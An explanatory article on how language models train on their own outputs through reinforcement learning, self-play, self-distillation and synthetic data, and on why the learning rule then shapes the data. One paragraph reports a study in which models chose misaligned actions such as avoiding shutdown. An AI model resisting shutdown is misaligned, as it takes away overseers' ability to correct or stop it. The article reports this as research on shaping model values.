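# Self-generated training data and the distinction between data and learning rule

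## Training on a fixed dataset and training on a model's own outputs

Self-generated training data are texts, answers or actions that an AI model produces and later trains on. In the textbook arrangement, by contrast, people collect a dataset and a separate procedure fits a model to it. An engineer chooses the data and the learning rule, and can change either without changing the other. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start their training roughly this way, on text from the web and other collections. In much of their later training, the model itself supplies part of the data. Whether engineers can still choose the data and the learning rule separately at that stage matters to anyone who wants to give a model particular values.

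### Weights, policies and rollouts

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad by some standard. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a training text. If the text reads "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is 4.6; at a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.7. A gradient step calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss on a batch of examples, then moves the weights slightly in that direction. The weights θ become θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size and ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the loss L. The optimiser is the rule for turning the gradient into a change in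 the weights. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, rescales the change separately for each weight.

A policy is the model treated as a probability distribution over outputs or actions, given an input. For the prompt 2 + 3 × 4, a weak policy might assign a probability of 0.6 to "14", 0.3 to "20" and the rest to other answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a chain of decisions in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because each state includes the earlier text, an early mistake changes every later state. A rollout is one output or sequence of actions sampled from the policy during training, such as a worked answer that ends in "20".

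Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example outputs, such as a tutor's worked sum ending in "14". Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own rollouts, weighted by a reward. For example, the model might attempt the same sum eight times. A checker gives 1 to each attempt that ends in "14" and 0 to the others, and the gradient step makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

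Those eight attempts are on-policy data, because the current policy produced them. The tutor's solution is off-policy, and so are another model's attempts, or attempts the same model made a thousand steps earlier. Those earlier attempts are still self-generated, so self-generated data can be on-policy or off-policy. According to the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, a glossary for reinforcement learning from human feedback, people who tune models on preferences often extend "on-policy" to outputs from the model as it was before tuning. Zhao and colleagues distinguish "on-policy" from "online", which in reinforcement learning usually means that new interaction continues during training, whereas an offline method works from a fixed dataset.

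The source of the training data affects what a model can learn. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates this with chess. Novices who watch a grandmaster see excellent moves, but in positions they will rarely reach. If they play without a coach instead, they practice in positions they will actually face, but get only one piece of feedback per game. A model that trains only on a stronger model's answers is like the novice watching the grandmaster. After an early mistake that the stronger model never makes, it drifts further and further from anything its training covered.

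Two measures recur in this field. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are: an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split about 0.47 bits, and a policy that always gives the same answer has none. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

The KL divergence is 0.74 bits if P is the even split and Q is the 90–10 split, and 0.53 bits if they are swapped. The order matters because the formula averages over samples from the first distribution. Thinking Machines links SFT to the order with the data first, and RL to the order with the model's own outputs first. Developers also use KL divergence to keep a policy close to an earlier version of itself, by adding a penalty to the loss when the policy moves away from that version.

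### The claim that the dataset decides

When the dataset is fixed, the data can be expected to shape the trained model more than the learning rule does. The average next-token loss equals the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence from the data to the model. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by bringing the model's distribution closer to that of the data. This target is the same for every optimiser. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) points out that language models would all end up as the same distribution if they could fit the target perfectly.

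James Betker (2023), in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, argued that this is close to what happens in practice. Betker had been at OpenAI for almost a year and had trained many generative models. Given enough weights and training time on one dataset, Betker wrote, nearly every model converges to the same point, and even image generators with different designs produce the same pictures. Betker concluded that the dataset determines a model's behaviour, so names like “ChatGPT” and “Claude” really refer to datasets. On this view, architecture, optimiser and other settings are only means of approximating the dataset efficiently.

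The post is short and gives no measurements. Its claim is about generative models trained on fixed datasets and should be judged as such.

Within those limits it has held up fairly well. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studied diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Models with different architectures and training procedures produced nearly identical images when given the same training data and starting noise. This happened both when a model was big enough to memorise a small dataset and when the dataset was so large that the model had to generalise. Two other families of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, showed no such agreement. The paper infers that these families fail to capture the data distribution. That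 inference seems too quick, since two generators could match the same distribution and still pair the images with different noise. But the result does show that a shared dataset doesn't determine everything about a generative model.

The best recent support comes from a study of language models. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 4.5 billion weights with six optimisers and compared their losses on held-out web text. Changing the optimiser mostly did not change which passages a model did relatively well on, which suggests that the optimiser has little effect on what a model learns. After 10,000 steps, losses under Muon, a newer optimiser, were about 0.07 lower than under Adam on every batch of text tested. The pattern also held under moderate changes of architecture, but not between the standard small model and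 one a twelfth as wide, which fits Betker's proviso about having enough weights. Replacing the web text with academic papers or computer code changed the pattern even under the same optimiser.

These comparisons average over batches, which can hide differences between models. Fehlauer and colleagues measured the KL divergence between models that differed only in their random seed. The models first became more similar, then diverged while their losses kept falling, and then slowly converged again. The smallest, with 14 million weights, ended about as far apart as they had started. Larger models ended closer together, but on rare words even they could finish further apart than they had started. The largest had only 410 million weights, so the trend with size supports Betker's view more than the raw results do.

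Equal loss does not guarantee equal ability either. *Nexus* (2026) compares the optimiser of the same name with AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, on a model with 3 billion weights. With the data in the same order, the two reached almost the same pretraining loss (1.602 with Nexus and 1.607 with AdamW), but average accuracy on later tests was 40.3% with Nexus and 37.4% with AdamW. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason to expect such gaps, which is that a neural network's loss has many low points and different optimisers take different paths to different ones. In its small experiments on handwritten digits, networks that learned the digits in stages forgot the earlier ones much more sharply under Adam than under Shampoo, another optimiser.

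Betker's "nothing else" is too strong, but a weaker version of the claim holds. When large models of similar design are trained for a long time on one fixed dataset, the data account for most of what the models do. The optimiser accounts for a smaller part, which can still matter.

### Two levers on a model's values

This distinction matters in practice to people who want to shape an AI's values. If those values depend mainly on the data, developers can read, filter and supplement the data before training starts, and outsiders could in principle inspect it too. But a clean dataset doesn't guarantee the intended values if the learning rule also has a large influence, so someone has to study what the training procedure does with the data.

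There is good evidence that training data can change a model's values. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. Each test question offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The baseline model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. Synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, making up about 1% of the training text, cut that to 9%, while a similar amount of text about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51%. After identical further training, and with a prompt asking for good conduct, the rates still differed, at 34% against 9%. These are choices between written options, which may poorly predict what a model does when it can act.

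The procedure can also change values. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that the SFT data largely set a model's stance on contested topics, and that later training on ordinary preference data rarely changed it. They then built a preference dataset that paired an answer supporting a position with one opposing it for each prompt. Using the same pairs, they trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model with three algorithms to prefer the supportive answers. On immigration, its average probability of taking a supportive stance rose by 0.53 under direct preference optimisation (DPO), by 0.15 under a related method called SimPO, and not at all under proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The researchers attributed the PPO result to its KL penalty, and the model's stance did shift more when they weakened the penalty.

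The three methods start from the same dataset of prepared pairs. DPO and SimPO train the policy directly on those pairs. PPO uses them to build a reward model, an automatic grader, and then trains the policy on answers that the policy itself writes. Switching to PPO therefore changed the text the model trained on as well as the learning rule.

### When the model writes its own data

With a fixed dataset, every batch can be listed before training begins, and the list is the same whichever optimiser is used. Zhang, Wang and colleagues build this into their definitions, which require the data to be independent of the starting weights. Rollouts cannot meet that condition because they come from the current policy, which depends on every gradient step so far and therefore on the learning rule. Changing the step size slightly changes the policy, which then writes slightly different answers for the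 next batch. The same is true, in varying degrees, of self-play, self-distillation (a model answers with a hint in its prompt, then trains to give the same answer without the hint) and training on model-written text. In all of these, choosing the learning rule partly determines the data, so "the dataset decides" and "the learning rule decides" are no longer separate explanations.

How much this proves depends on what counts as the learning rule. Neuroscientists often use the term narrowly. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, for example, separates the learning rule (how the parameters change) from the objective and the architecture. The argument about self-generated data requires a broader definition, in which the learning rule is everything that turns data into changed weights: the loss, the optimiser, the step size and the refresh schedule, which sets how often the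 updated model produces new training data.

An experiment in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows why the refresh schedule belongs on the list. A model with 7 billion weights was trained to solve mathematics problems in fewer words. It wrote eight answers to each question, and a filter kept only correct answers under a length limit. In one version, the current policy supplied fresh answers throughout training. In the other, the model wrote a batch large enough for 50 steps, trained on it, and repeated this seven times. Both versions used the same sampling procedure and filter. The model's solutions quickly became shorter and stayed accurate with fresh answers, but with the stale batches they shortened only modestly and accuracy fell substantially.

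Researchers already have trouble separating data from learning rule when they explain why one method beats another. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that RL causes less forgetting in language models than SFT does, and attributes the difference mainly to on-policy data and less to features such as the KL penalty. One reader could conclude that data matter most and another that the choice of algorithm matters most, and both readings would fit the experiment.

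Even on the wide definition, the learning rule excludes outside inputs, meaning whatever the loop does not produce: the starting weights, the prompts, the environment, the reward, the filter and any human-written data. The formula that converts a reward of 1 into a weight change is part of the learning rule, while the checker's decision to award the 1 is an outside input. This line is partly a matter of convention, but it matters because outside inputs such as filters and human-written text affect whether training ends in model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when models train repeatedly on model outputs. If the reward and the filter counted as part of the learning rule, the claim that the rule determines the data would be true almost by definition, and would give a developer very little help in deciding what to change.

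## How reinforcement learning, self-play, self-distillation and synthetic data produce training data

Every loop in which a model trains on its own outputs needs prompts, a way to sample outputs, a way to score or discard them, an update to the weights, and a schedule for sampling again. The loops differ in how many of these parts the model supplies. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model supplies little besides the answers. In some recent self-play systems, it also writes the questions and helps train the grader.

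### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) dominate reinforcement learning in current language-model training, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). Both are policy-gradient methods, which raise the average reward by changing the policy directly.

If r(y) is the reward for an answer y, the average reward is J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y), where π_θ(y) is the probability that a policy with weights θ gives that answer. The sum covers every answer the model could write, which is far too many to list. But ∇π_θ equals π_θ ∇log π_θ, so the gradient is also an average over the model's own samples:

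∇J(θ) = E[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)], with y sampled from π_θ

The training program samples rollouts, multiplies the gradient of each rollout's log-probability by its reward, and averages the results. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, shows that the SFT gradient has the same form, with a weight of 1 for every answer in the dataset.

GRPO compares several answers to the same question. Take the sum 2 + 3 × 4 again, with a policy that gives "14" a probability of 0.6 and "20" a probability of 0.3. Suppose four rollouts end in "14", "20", "20" and "14", so that the checker awards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean reward is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives "advantages" of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a sound first step in a wrong answer counts against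 the model as much as the slip that ruined it. If ℓ₁ to ℓ₄ are the average log-probabilities per token of the four rollouts, the first step moves the weights in the direction

¼(∇ℓ₁ − ∇ℓ₂ − ∇ℓ₃ + ∇ℓ₄)

The effect is easy to calculate if each answer is a single token and the step acts directly on the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. With a step size of 0.2, the score for "14" rises by 0.1 and the score for "20" falls by 0.1. The probability of "14" then rises from 0.60 to 0.64, and that of "20" falls from 0.30 to 0.26. The next four rollouts come from this new policy. A step size of 0.4 would have raised the probability of "14" to 0.68.

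If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens to about 16% of groups of four when the success rate is 0.6, and to 66% when it is 0.9. As the model masters a question in a GRPO run, it therefore stops learning from it, even though the question is still in the dataset. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, and within 100 steps more than half of its batches had no variation in reward.

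The original GRPO run used about 144,000 mathematics questions and sampled 64 answers to each. A reward model scored the answers, and a KL penalty kept the policy near a reference version. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The run took one gradient step after each round of sampling. Developers often take several because generating text is slow, so the later steps use rollouts from a slightly older policy. PPO and GRPO correct for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. They also limit the gain from moving that ratio far from 1.

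In their survey, Yang and colleagues sort rewards by source into reward models trained on human or AI preferences, fixed rules such as an answer key or a set of software tests, and language models acting as judges. Unlike an answer key, a reward model can change during training. In one variant in *DeepSeekMath*, the reward model kept training on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% older data. Another method in the survey takes its preference labels from an earlier checkpoint of the model being trained. In both cases, the policy influences its own scores as well as its answers.

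### Self-play, where the model supplies the opponent or the task

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is the classic example of self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with a neural network with random weights. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations and produces its own probability for each move. The same network and search play both sides, and the rules of the game determine the result, which is scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then moves the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and its predicted results towards the actual ones. The search normally chooses better moves than the network alone, so each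 game gives the network better moves to learn from.

AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate training games and 64 to train its networks. The games contained no human play, yet AlphaZero came to play each of the twelve most popular human openings frequently. This suggests that a strict outside input, here the rules of chess, can narrow the range of data that a self-taught player generates.

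AlphaGo Zero and its successor, AlphaZero, differed in when they updated the network that generated self-play games. In AlphaGo Zero, the best network so far generated all the games, and a newer network replaced it only after winning more than 55% of the games between them. The model's own results therefore helped determine when the source of its training data changed. AlphaZero removed this test and always generated games with the latest weights.

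AlphaZero's developers still had to supply the game. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write its own problems too. The model plays two roles with one set of weights. As proposer, it looks at some of its earlier tasks and writes a short program and an input for it. The program might reverse a list, and the input might be [1, 2, 3]. Python runs the program and records the output. The system rejects programs that fail, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. As solver, the model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks the answer.

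The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

- 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds
- 1 minus the success rate otherwise

A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns the proposer a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.125. The paper explains this as a preference for moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks the solver can still sometimes do. As the solver improves, old tasks earn less, so the proposer has to find new ones. Both rewards then update the shared weights, and the cycle repeats. Every valid task joins a store of examples for later proposals, even if it earned no reward.

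The loop began with a single seed task, a function that returns its input unchanged. It raised the average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 for a coding model with 7 billion weights. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of similar type, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. "Zero data" is an overstatement, because the starting model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. The gain also depended heavily on the starting model, since the same loop raised Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, by only 3.2 points.

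Many successors in 2026 vary in how much they leave to the model. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses one set of weights for both roles and applies the idea to optimisation problems. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) alternates between training a proposer and a separate solver. While the proposer trains, the solver stays frozen and attempts each task eight times, solely to measure the task's difficulty. The solver then trains on new rollouts that it generates.

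The sources of tasks and answers also vary. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares several of these systems. SPICE writes its questions and reference answers from existing documents, and R-Few uses labelled examples to guide its questions. Agent0 treats the model's most frequent answer as correct. Choosing answers this way requires no documents or labelled examples, but it also rewards mistakes that the model makes consistently.

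*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also trains the grader inside the loop. A Challenger writes tasks on which the Solver will score badly, the Solver learns to score well on them, and a Judge provides the scores. The Solver trains only on the tasks where its answers varied most in quality. The Judge then trains on pairs of answers whose ranking the researchers assume in advance. They assume that the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering, and that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt.

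J-Zero scored 4.2 points higher than the self-play baselines on tests with checkable answers, and 8.0 points higher on tests without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the baselines declined after two. But nothing outside the loop confirms that the supposedly better answer in a particular pair is better. The loop also relied on outside help at the start, since the Judge began as an existing reward model.

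In Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues' *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), even the starting weights were random. A generator writes small programs in a minimal computer language, and a learner trains to predict the bytes they output. The generator gets a higher reward when the gradient from a program's output lines up with the recent direction of the learner's weight updates. The reward formula rescales this comparison using AdamW's current step size for each weight, so the optimiser's internal state helps determine which data the learner trains on next.

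The learner's loss on real text, images and music fell along a predictable curve as computing power increased. Training on random programs from a fixed distribution gave much slower progress. The researchers never used natural data for a gradient step, but they did use web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. They also chose the reward formula after trying several alternatives at small scale.

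Self-play with model-written tasks is still much less established than GRPO. *Absolute Zero* used models of at most 14 billion weights and *J-Zero* used models of at most 8 billion, which are small by current standards.

### Self-distillation, where a better-informed copy does the scoring

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), an early version of this idea, needs only an answer key and ordinary fine-tuning. It prompts a model to solve problems step by step and keeps the solutions that reach the right answer. When the model fails, STaR gives it the correct answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. STaR then fine-tunes the model on both kinds of solution, without the answer in the prompt, and repeats the process.

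STaR would give the four rollouts from the GRPO example weights of 1, 0, 0 and 1, keeping the first and last and ignoring the others. The model would therefore learn from its successes but not directly from its mistakes. STaR also checks only the final answer against the answer key, not the reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses is right half the time, and its poor reasoning then enters the training data. The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, couldn't begin to improve this way even on arithmetic.

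How often the model generates new answers during training also matters. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of this kind of filtering on a model with 1.3 billion weights. Both kept only correct answers, but the starting model wrote all the answers in one version, and the current model wrote them in the other. The two performed about equally early in training, when the current model still resembled the starting one. Later, the version that used the current model's answers performed clearly better.

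Distillation is a richer way to score text. It trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In the older, off-policy form, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation the student writes, and the teacher only calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, gives the resulting advantage for each token as

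log π_teacher − log π_student

Suppose the student wrote "20" with probability 0.3 and the teacher would have given it 0.03. The advantage is then −2.3. If the student wrote "14" with probability 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the advantage is +0.4. Each token gets its own advantage, so a long answer produces thousands of separate signals, whereas GRPO gives one number for the whole answer.

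With a separate teacher, the scores come from outside the model. Three papers from January 2026 replaced the teacher with a copy of the student whose prompt contains extra information. That information differs between the papers, but in all three methods the student copy gets only the question and writes the rollout, and the gradient changes only the student's side.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, put an expert's answer to the same question in the teacher's prompt. Their teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher changes as the student learns. The researchers show that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of

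r(y) = log π(y | question, demonstration) − log π(y | question)

An answer earns a high reward if the expert's example makes the model more likely to give it. The method works only if the example makes the model a good teacher. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with the demonstration. This is less impressive than it sounds, since the demonstration already contains the right choice. More usefully, Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They expected this closeness to reduce forgetting.

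Experts are not always available. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) instead uses feedback from the environment, such as an error message or the details of a failed software test. In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher copy receives the feedback and recalculates the probabilities of the tokens the student already wrote. The probabilities fall only at the few tokens where the mistake is.

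If another of the student's attempts at the question succeeded, the teacher's prompt can include that attempt as a model solution, so the extra information is also self-generated. But if every attempt fails and the environment returns only a score of 0, the teacher copy has no useful extra information, and the method, like GRPO, can't learn from that question.

On recent programming problems, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for GRPO, and needed a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final score. On science questions and tool use, where the environment gave only a score, it averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. GRPO did better on biology questions, where a Qwen model with 8 billion weights had reached 59.9% after five hours of training, against 56.8% with self-distillation.

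Zhao, Xie and colleagues gave the teacher copy a reference solution to each mathematics problem. The prompt asked for a fresh solution in the model's own words, but the teacher only calculated probabilities for the student's text. The reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities for stylistic tokens more than for mathematical ones. Stylistic tokens dominated the training signal until the researchers capped how much any single token could contribute.

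*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods by whether the extra information is a trusted solution or feedback from the environment. The difference affects how much control people have over training, because they can read expert demonstrations before it starts, while error messages and successful attempts do not exist until the model has produced something.

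Distillation is now common in training large models. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among those trained with its newer forms, which include learning from several specialist teachers at once. Self-distillation has been used in at least one product, Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5. During training, a judge model looked for common bugs in Composer's rollouts and inserted a hint where it found one. Composer then learned to behave as if the hint were there. Research interest has also grown quickly. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), from November, cites more than a dozen papers from the same year on self-distillation and related methods.

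### Text that one model writes for its successor

In the slowest loop, developers generate text with a finished model, process it, and use it to train a later model. *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Lambert's lecture accompanying the RLHF Book, uses "synthetic data" for any training data that an AI model helped to generate. This category is broader than self-generated data. For example, answers from a competitor's model are synthetic but off-policy, and training on them does not form a loop, because a loop requires data from an earlier version of the model being trained.

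A typical pipeline begins with a small set of example prompts. A model writes many more like them, and the same model or another one answers each prompt. Filters remove duplicates and weak answers, sometimes using another model as judge, and a later model is trained on the rest by SFT. A model can also compare pairs of answers to create preference data for reinforcement learning. For tasks with no single right answer, models now write a detailed rubric for each prompt, which judges use to score rollouts.

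These datasets have grown quickly. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Cost is one reason. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs at least a dollar and an AI judgement less than a cent. Model-written text has largely replaced human writing for SFT answers, but leading companies still value human preference data, and people still create most benchmarks and reference answers. Large developers may also train a big model that they never release and use it to make data for the models they do release.

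Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022 and used for its Claude models, applies this approach to conduct. People write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model answers a prompt, then criticises and revises its answer according to a principle picked from the list, for example by checking whether the answer encourages violence. After several rounds with different principles, only the prompt and the final revision go into an SFT dataset. The trained model learns to produce the revised answer at the first attempt, with no principle in its prompt. This resembles self-distillation, with the constitution as the extra information, except that the text is written in advance.

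In a second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual. People wrote the principles, but the model interprets them in each case. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisier than AI preference data but less biased. Averaging over more examples reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias that affects every example, such as the tendency of language models to rate their own answers higher.

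### How much each loop depends on the model

None of these loops is entirely closed. Even Cowsik and colleagues chose the programming language, the reward formula and the settings. Ordinary GRPO on a fixed set of questions is among the least closed, but the model still writes every answer it learns from. The table shows who or what controls each part of some of the main systems. In most of them the developers choose the refresh schedule, but the model's abilities can still affect it, as in AlphaGo Zero.

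| System | Prompts | Outputs | Scores | Filter | Refresh schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* | Existing questions | Current policy | Reward model built from the same base model | None, but groups with equal scores have no effect | Developers: before every update |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of the game | Best network so far, with search | Rules of the game | None | The model's results: when a new network clearly beats the old one |
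| AlphaZero | Rules of the game | Latest network, with search | Rules of the game | None | Developers: continuous |
| Absolute Zero | The model | The model | Python, plus the solver's success rate for proposed tasks | Python | Developers: every round |
| J-Zero | Challenger | Solver | Judge, which trains on the loop's own outputs | Tasks with the widest spread of scores | Developers: every phase |
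| STaR | Existing problems | The model, with the answer supplied after a failure | Answer key | Answer key | Developers: once per round of fine-tuning |
| Self-distillation with demonstrations | Existing questions | Student copy | Teacher copy with an expert's answer | None | Developers: throughout training |
| Self-distillation with feedback | Existing questions | Student copy | Teacher copy with an error message or a successful attempt | None, but questions with no useful feedback have no effect | Developers: throughout training |
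| Constitutional AI, first stage | Existing prompts | The model | The model's critiques, based on human-written principles | Only the final revision stays | Developers: once per dataset |

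## The argument that the learning rule determines the data

When the dataset is fixed, the learning rule A turns the starting weights θ₀ and the data D into the final weights:

θ_final = A(θ₀, D)

In these terms, Betker's claim is that changing A while keeping D makes little difference to large models trained long enough.

In a loop, the data have an equation of their own:

D_t = sample(π_t, E, F)

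θ_{t+1} = A(θ_t, D_t)

Here π_t is the policy with weights θ_t, E is the environment, including the prompts and the reward, and F is the filter. The first batch, D₀, comes from the starting policy, so the learning rule doesn't affect it. D₁ comes from a policy with weights A(θ₀, D₀), and D₂ from one with weights A(A(θ₀, D₀), D₁). Continuing the substitution, we can write every later dataset in terms of the starting weights, the other outside inputs, the rule A and the random draws made during sampling, so no dataset is left as a free choice. A developer who replaces A also replaces every batch after the first, unless someone records the batches from one run and gives them to another learner.

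The equations don't give the size of the effect. It could be tiny if the environment and filter led to nearly the same data under every policy. But a small preference in a filter is enough to make it large.

### A phrase that starts in 1% of answers

Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in 1% of its answers, and a filter keeps answers with the phrase 1.1 times as often as answers without it. Perhaps the developers wanted confident answers and never thought about the phrase, which sounds confident. Assume that the samples are very large and the model fits each batch exactly in one pass.

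The odds of the phrase start at 1 to 99. Filtering multiplies them by 1.1, so the phrase appears in 1.1% of the kept answers and, after training, in 1.1% of the model's answers. If the developers repeat the process, each round multiplies the odds by 1.1 again, so after t rounds they are 1.1ᵗ/99. Since 1.1⁵⁰ is about 117, the phrase appears in about 54% of answers after 50 rounds.

Now suppose the developers sample and filter once, and train on the same kept answers for 50 passes. The first pass raises the share to 1.1%, and the other 49 change nothing, because the model already matches the data. The starting model, the filter and the number of passes are the same as before. Only the refresh schedule differs. Intermediate schedules give intermediate results:

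| New sample every | Samples in 50 passes | Final share of answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 50 | 54% |
| 2 passes | 25 | 9.9% |
| 5 passes | 10 | 2.6% |
| 10 passes | 5 | 1.6% |
| 50 passes | 1 | 1.1% |

Inspecting the first filtered batch would not help anyone predict which of these will happen, because in all five cases about 11 in every 1,000 answers contain the phrase.

The step size also matters. If each update moved the logarithm of the odds only a tenth of the way to its target, 50 rounds of fresh samples would bring the phrase to just 1.6% of answers. With a single reused batch, the phrase would still reach 1.1%, but more slowly. Chance also matters when samples are small. If the filter kept only 100 answers per round, the first batch would have about a one in three chance of lacking the phrase, and a model that fitted that batch exactly would never use the phrase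 again.

Real models don't fit their data exactly, and training on one kind of answer affects other kinds, so the 54% figure is not a forecast. The example shows only how repeated sampling can compound a preference that is barely detectable in any one batch.

### Performative prediction

Statistics and machine learning already have a theory of data that depend on the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank later retrains its model on recent loans, the data reflect its earlier decisions. The paper writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with weights θ.

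A model can then be best in two ways. A *stable* model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An *optimal* model has the lowest loss when we judge each model on the data that its own use would produce.

A coin whose bias depends on the forecast, adapted here from an example in the paper, illustrates the difference. The model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. There the forecast and the true probability are both 75%, so the model is stable. But the optimal θ is 1/3, where the forecast is 83% and the true probability is about 77%. This forecast is further from the true probability, but it makes the coin more predictable, and the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183.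 Repeated retraining and a procedure that accounts for its own influence therefore end with different models and different data, even though both use squared error and the same coin.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε limits how far the data can move when the weights change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If the developer takes single gradient steps instead of retraining fully each time, the proven limit on ε also depends on the step size.

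Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. A model that fully refits each time alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and is wrong every time. If the model takes small gradient steps instead, its prediction falls when it is above 1/2 and rises when it is below, so it ends up hovering around 1/2, the optimal prediction. Its squared error is then close to 1/4, compared with 1 for full refitting, so the size of the update affects the long-run behaviour as well as the speed.

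*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a more general result, for "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Picking at random among the successive models such an algorithm produces gives a mixture that is stable in the long run, however the model affects the data. A single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be computationally intractable.

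Researchers have extended these ideas to generative models. According to the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), retraining a generative model on its own outputs converges if those outputs make up a small enough part of the training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports results on language models consistent with earlier findings that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise this kind of retraining.

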